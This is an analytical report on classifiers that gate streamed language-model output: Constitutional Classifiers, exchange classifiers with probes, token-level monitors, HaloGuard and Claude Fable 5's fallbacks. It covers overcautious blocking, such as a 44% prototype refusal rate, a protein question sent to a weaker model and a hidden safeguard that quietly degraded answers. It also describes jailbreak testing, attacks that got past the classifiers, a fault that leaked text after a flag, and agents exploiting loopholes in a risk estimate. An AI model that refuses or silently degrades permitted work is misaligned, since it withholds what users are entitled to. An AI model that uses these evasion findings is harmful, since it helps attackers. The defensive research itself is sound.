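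The per-action risk limit is a separate problem. Even a gate that used the true rule allowed many explosions when the limit was 10%, because 25 actions at that risk lead to at least one explosion 93% of the time.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theory may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They also don't know how to correct for errors when a neural network approximates the posteriors, or how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimate. The records of harm pose another difficulty, because as long as they are accurate, no data can distinguish the theory that predicts harm from the theory that predicts recorded harm. With a small enough α, both theories remain plausible, so the gate could block the first attempt to tamper with the records if tampering counts as harm. A gate that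 followed only the most probable theory might not block it.

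## Gates on streamed text in deployed systems

Chat products usually display a reply while the model is still writing it. A gate has to decide repeatedly as the text grows, but its training labels usually describe whole exchanges as harmful or harmless. The gate also can't take back text that a user has already read.

An early safety gate avoided this problem by judging finished text. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone got hurt. A language model wrote short continuations, and the system kept only those that passed. The researchers paid people to find injuries that the classifier missed and trained it on those examples. This doubled the time people needed to find another missed injury with a search tool, from 13 to 26 minutes.

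### Holding back, cutting off and rerouting

A product that streams text can delay the display to give the gate time to react. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and the display stays 50 tokens behind, the first words appear one second late. The user sees no harmful text as long as the gate reacts within 50 tokens of where the harm begins. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer like this for the most severe kinds of harm.

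Cutting off a reply as soon as the gate fires doesn't delay replies to other users. But the user whose reply is cut off keeps the text already shown, and a false block leaves them with an incomplete answer.

The product can also reroute the request to a model that is less able to do harm. A false block then does less damage because the user still gets an answer, so the gate should fire at a lower risk threshold. Suppose a harmful answer does nine times as much damage as a good answer does good. By the earlier formula, a gate that can only refuse should do so when the risk exceeds 10%. If the weaker model's answer is worth 80% as much as the original, the gate should reroute when the risk exceeds about 2%. Rerouting works best before the first token appears, because a later switch has to replace text that the user has already read.

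### Predicting the label of the whole output

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make weapons. It uses two language models as classifiers, one that reads the user's input and one that reads the model's output as it appears. Their "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules, which might allow an explanation of high-school chemistry but forbid instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. Another language model writes training examples for each rule, and the developers add translations and paraphrases.

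After every token, the output classifier predicts whether the complete output will be harmful. In the basic version of its training, each prefix gets the complete output's label, as with copied grades, so the ideal prediction is one minus the value function. But a product that stops a reply can't change its mind when the risk falls again. Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually replace the current risk with the highest risk so far:

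training risk = (1 − ω) × current risk + ω × highest risk so far

The weight ω rises from 0 at the start of training to 1 three quarters of the way through. Suppose the classifier gives a harmless reply risks of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 at three successive tokens. With ω = 0, the loss at the last token depends on that token's risk and is −log(1 − 0.2), or 0.22. With ω = 1, it depends on the highest risk so far and is −log(1 − 0.8), or 1.61. Sharma and colleagues found that discouraging brief spikes in this way improved performance. But using the maximum can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token provides a learning signal, so they phase it in.

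The prototype was hard to get past. Testers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying to get it to answer ten forbidden questions, and no submitted attack got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site.

An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of the attack attempts in a held-out set, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points. This is a net increase of about 19 conversations, and with such a small count the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. With broader rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method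 had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

### Blocks that come too late

The 95% figure comes from complete outputs, so it could include replies that the gate would stop only after the user had seen the harmful part. Sharma and colleagues checked for this using 10,000 outputs produced in response to attacks, of which the system blocked 96.7%. Where only the output classifier had caught the attack, they cut the text off at the token where the risk first crossed the threshold, and a language model judged whether the text up to that point was already harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. Since the system never blocked another 3.3%, up to about 4.5% of attempts may have produced harmful text.

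The 1.17% figure may make the output classifier look faster than it is, because the total includes attempts that the input classifier stopped before the model wrote anything. If the input classifier had stopped 8,000 attempts and the output classifier another 1,670, 7% of the output classifier's blocks would have been late.

The software around a classifier can cause delays too. During the prototype's test, a fault let users receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged harmful content. A test of the classifier alone wouldn't reveal such a fault.

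### Reading the prompt and reply together

Some replies look harmless until one reads the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replace the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. They tested four systems at Anthropic. The last uses a small probe and calls a larger classifier only when needed. They counted an attack as a serious failure if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

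| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious failures | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 test queries | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's introduction compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The table gives a fairer comparison because its first row is Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of queries. Most of the apparent improvement therefore didn't come from the final design. Two of the other systems refused fewer queries than the final one.

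The reduction in cost is much clearer. If the older design still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the final design would add less than 1%.

The final system also had the lowest rate of serious failures, but the counts are small. At the oldest system's failure rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also used different guarded models and partly different questions. Testers in the bounty programme found no attack on the third system that got all eight questions answered in enough detail, but experts outside the programme later found attacks on it that worked across most questions.

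### Smoothing and weighting the risk

The final system's first stage is a linear probe on the hidden states from all the generator's layers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for a 27-billion-parameter generator, this probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

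During training, the system averages the probe's log-odds of harm over 16 tokens. Suppose 15 tokens have log-odds of −3, a risk of about 5%, and one has log-odds of +10, which is near certainty. The average is −2.2, so the smoothed risk is only 10%. This prevents a single odd token from stopping a reply, but it delays the response to real harm. If the log-odds jump from −3 to +3 and stay there, the average takes eight tokens to reach a risk of 50%. In use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

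The second change concerns harmless openings. Suppose two replies begin with the same general introduction to a chemical, and then one gives instructions for making a weapon while the other discusses safety rules. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the risk for the shared opening towards 0.5. That is the right forecast, but a gate that stopped there would block a harmless reply before any harm had appeared. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

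w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z_s/τ)

Here z_t is the smoothed log-odds of harm at token t, the sum runs over all scored tokens, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high-risk tokens. For example, if τ = 1 and a harmful exchange has log-odds of −3 at 100 harmless tokens and +3 at 20 harmful ones, the harmless tokens get 1.2% of the total weight, compared with 83% if every token counted equally. The probe can therefore assign a low risk to the opening with almost no increase in the loss, even though the whole exchange has the label "harmful".

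The same weights penalise false alarms. In a harmless exchange of 120 tokens with log-odds of +3 at one token and −3 at the rest, that one token gets 77% of the weight. The probe therefore learns to detect harm that has already appeared rather than to forecast how the reply will end. This suits a gate that must keep harmful text off the screen, but the scores no longer estimate the value function.

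On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both worked best. The combination also beat the 2025 method based on the highest risk so far. The test counted an attack as blocked if the classifier fired at any point in the reply, however late. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate how many attacks succeeded.

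### The second stage

When the probe's risk crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and the system combines their log-odds:

final log-odds = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe sent about 55,000 of every million queries to the second stage, and the complete system flagged about 500. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received. This lets the developer set a low threshold for the probe, since a false alarm there leads to only one extra check.

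The two stages also complement each other. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than another separate classifier's scores did. Combining the larger classifier with the probe also reduced successful attacks more than combining it with the other classifier did. This is expected when two gates make different mistakes, although the researchers chose the best weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it.

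OpenAI also uses a cascade. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage checks whether the content concerns a high-risk topic such as biology, and if it does, a classifier that uses more compute examines it. A topic filter can be simpler than an attack detector, but it also has to send harmless questions about the topic to the second stage.

### Labels for individual tokens

A developer can also label the harmful part of a reply directly. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, compared this with the common shortcut of applying a classifier trained on complete replies to partial ones. The results for 7-billion-parameter models were:

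| Training and use | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on complete replies, reads complete replies | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| Trained on complete replies, checks every token | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, checks every token | 2.3% | 2.8% |

The shortcut flagged more than a third of the harmless replies. The researchers' own model, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from labels for each token as well as for the complete reply. A language model first marks the harmful sentences, and the researchers then label the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as harmful. These token labels are crude, since "house" counts as harmful in a sentence about breaking into a house, but they give the monitor some information about where the harm is.

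The training loss also contains a term that makes the two kinds of prediction agree:

−log(1 − c + c × m)

Here c is the predicted probability that the complete reply is harmful, and m is the highest probability of harm for any token. When c is 0.9, raising m from 0.2 to 0.95 reduces the loss from 1.27 to 0.05. Removing this loss term lowered F1, which combines misses and false alarms, by 0.9 to 5.4 points, depending on the model's size.

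The monitor that Li and colleagues tested stops a reply after flagging k tokens. As they increased k, the share of stopped replies that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful replies caught fell from 99% to 91%. The count never resets, so a long harmless reply is more likely to be stopped than a short one.

On average, the monitor stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens. The harmful replies in the dataset averaged 416 words, so a user might see about 75 words of a typical one. The harmful words were spread fairly evenly through the replies, so some of those 75 words would probably be harmful.

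### Guards that judge the prompt

Lenin and colleagues' guard, HaloGuard 2.0, uses a more precise label called the *onset*, the first character of the passage that makes a reply unsafe. Tokens before the onset get the label "safe", and the rest get "unsafe". In replies that start safely, tokens within 16 positions of the onset count three to five times as much in the loss, because they determine when the guard fires.

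These labels helped little at first because 98% of the unsafe replies in the original training data were harmful from the first token. The guard could reduce its loss by judging the prompt alone, which explains why it did badly on the matched pairs of safe and unsafe replies mentioned earlier. In 46% of the 332 pairs it flagged both replies, and in 40% it flagged neither. It never flagged only the safe reply, although a guard that read the replies and sometimes confused them would have done so in some pairs. On the unsafe replies, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

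Lenin and colleagues first tried relabelling about 19,000 borderline replies as safe. This halved the false flags, but the share of unsafe replies the guard caught also fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because it had learned to treat whole topics as safe. They then generated 106,043 new replies in pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. About half of the unsafe answers started harmlessly. Both answers in a pair came from the same language model, so the guard couldn't tell them apart by writing style. They trained a copy of the guard on these pairs and averaged its weights with those of the original, which raised F1 on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6.

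The released guard still flagged 14.3% of the safe replies in these benchmarks and missed 19.5% of the unsafe ones. Those rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because the benchmarks contain many borderline replies and production traffic is mostly ordinary. Some of the errors also reflect wrong benchmark labels, which the researchers found in 19% of the 3,107 errors they reviewed from an earlier version. But they based some of the new training pairs on the guard's mistakes on these same benchmarks, so it may do worse on unfamiliar data.

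A higher F1 doesn't guarantee earlier detection, either. In an earlier round of this work, the copy trained only on matched pairs had an F1 4.7 points lower than the averaged guard, but its recall at the onset of harm was 72.6%, compared with 47.6% for the averaged guard.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's outputs to train a competing one. When a classifier fired, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the product told the user. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in less than 5% of sessions. The announcement also warns that the classifiers were set cautiously and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

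Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback to the weaker model. Some of the prompts used by independent testers also led to refusals or answers from Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

The classifier may have applied its rule correctly when it blocked the protein question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A classifier could apply that rule perfectly and still block a pupil's homework question. "False positive" can therefore mean either a mistake in applying the rule or a harmless request that the rule covers. Better training reduces the mistakes, but letting the harmless requests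 through requires a narrower rule.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms or lab results should now rarely trigger a fallback, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger one. Anthropic's later announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, applies the 85% figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both statements can be true if such requests caused nearly all the fallbacks.

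Anthropic reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool, Claude Code. The same announcement describes this drop as 60% fewer false positives. Part of the drop comes from a new rule that allows users to search for software vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

Fable 5 also launched with a hidden safeguard that gave worse answers to requests for help developing frontier language models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, the company apologised, made the safeguard visible and had Opus 4.8 answer these requests too.

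Anthropic defended the hidden version as a way to limit false blocks. In a statement that the user frb1 reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower. It also warned Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The trade-off is plausible, but users can't report a false block they don't notice, so hiding the gate also removes a source of information about its errors.

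### Reading a published flag rate

A flag rate puts an upper limit on false blocks. If a gate flags 0.05% of queries, it can't falsely block more than 500 in a million. But those blocks may affect mostly a few people. If 2,000 of those million queries come from legitimate biology research and all 500 false blocks are among them, the gate blocks a quarter of the research queries. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and the probe in the 2026 system flagged more harmless science requests than the separate classifiers did.

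Anthropic also reports the rates in different units, per query for the 2026 classifiers and per session for Fable 5. If a session contains 20 queries and each has an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a fallback, 4.9% of sessions will have at least one. Outsiders can't convert one rate into the other without knowing how long sessions are and how fallbacks cluster.

A gate's flag rate can fall because the gate has become more accurate or because it has become more lenient. Suppose a biology classifier flags 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. After an 85% drop, it flags 1,500, which could include all 100 harmful requests or only 15. Anthropic checked that its new biology classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use content, but it didn't give a miss rate in its August announcement.

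Tests with known attacks give some evidence about misses. At launch, one of Anthropic's partners found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn cybersecurity requests, with or without 30 public attack techniques. The announcement doesn't give the number of requests. Zero failures in 100 independent requests would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

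Even an exact failure rate on test queries doesn't measure a determined attacker's chance of success. The one serious failure in 198,000 queries to the 2026 system took a tester 30 hours to find. Someone who finds such an attack can reuse it until the developer notices, so how long an attack takes to find and how long the developer takes to respond are more informative than the failure rate per query.

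Outsiders would learn much more if developers graded random samples of their traffic and published the results by topic. Grading 1,000 flagged queries would give the share of mistaken flags to within about three percentage points. Measuring misses would take far more work, because harmful queries are probably very rare among those the gate doesn't flag.
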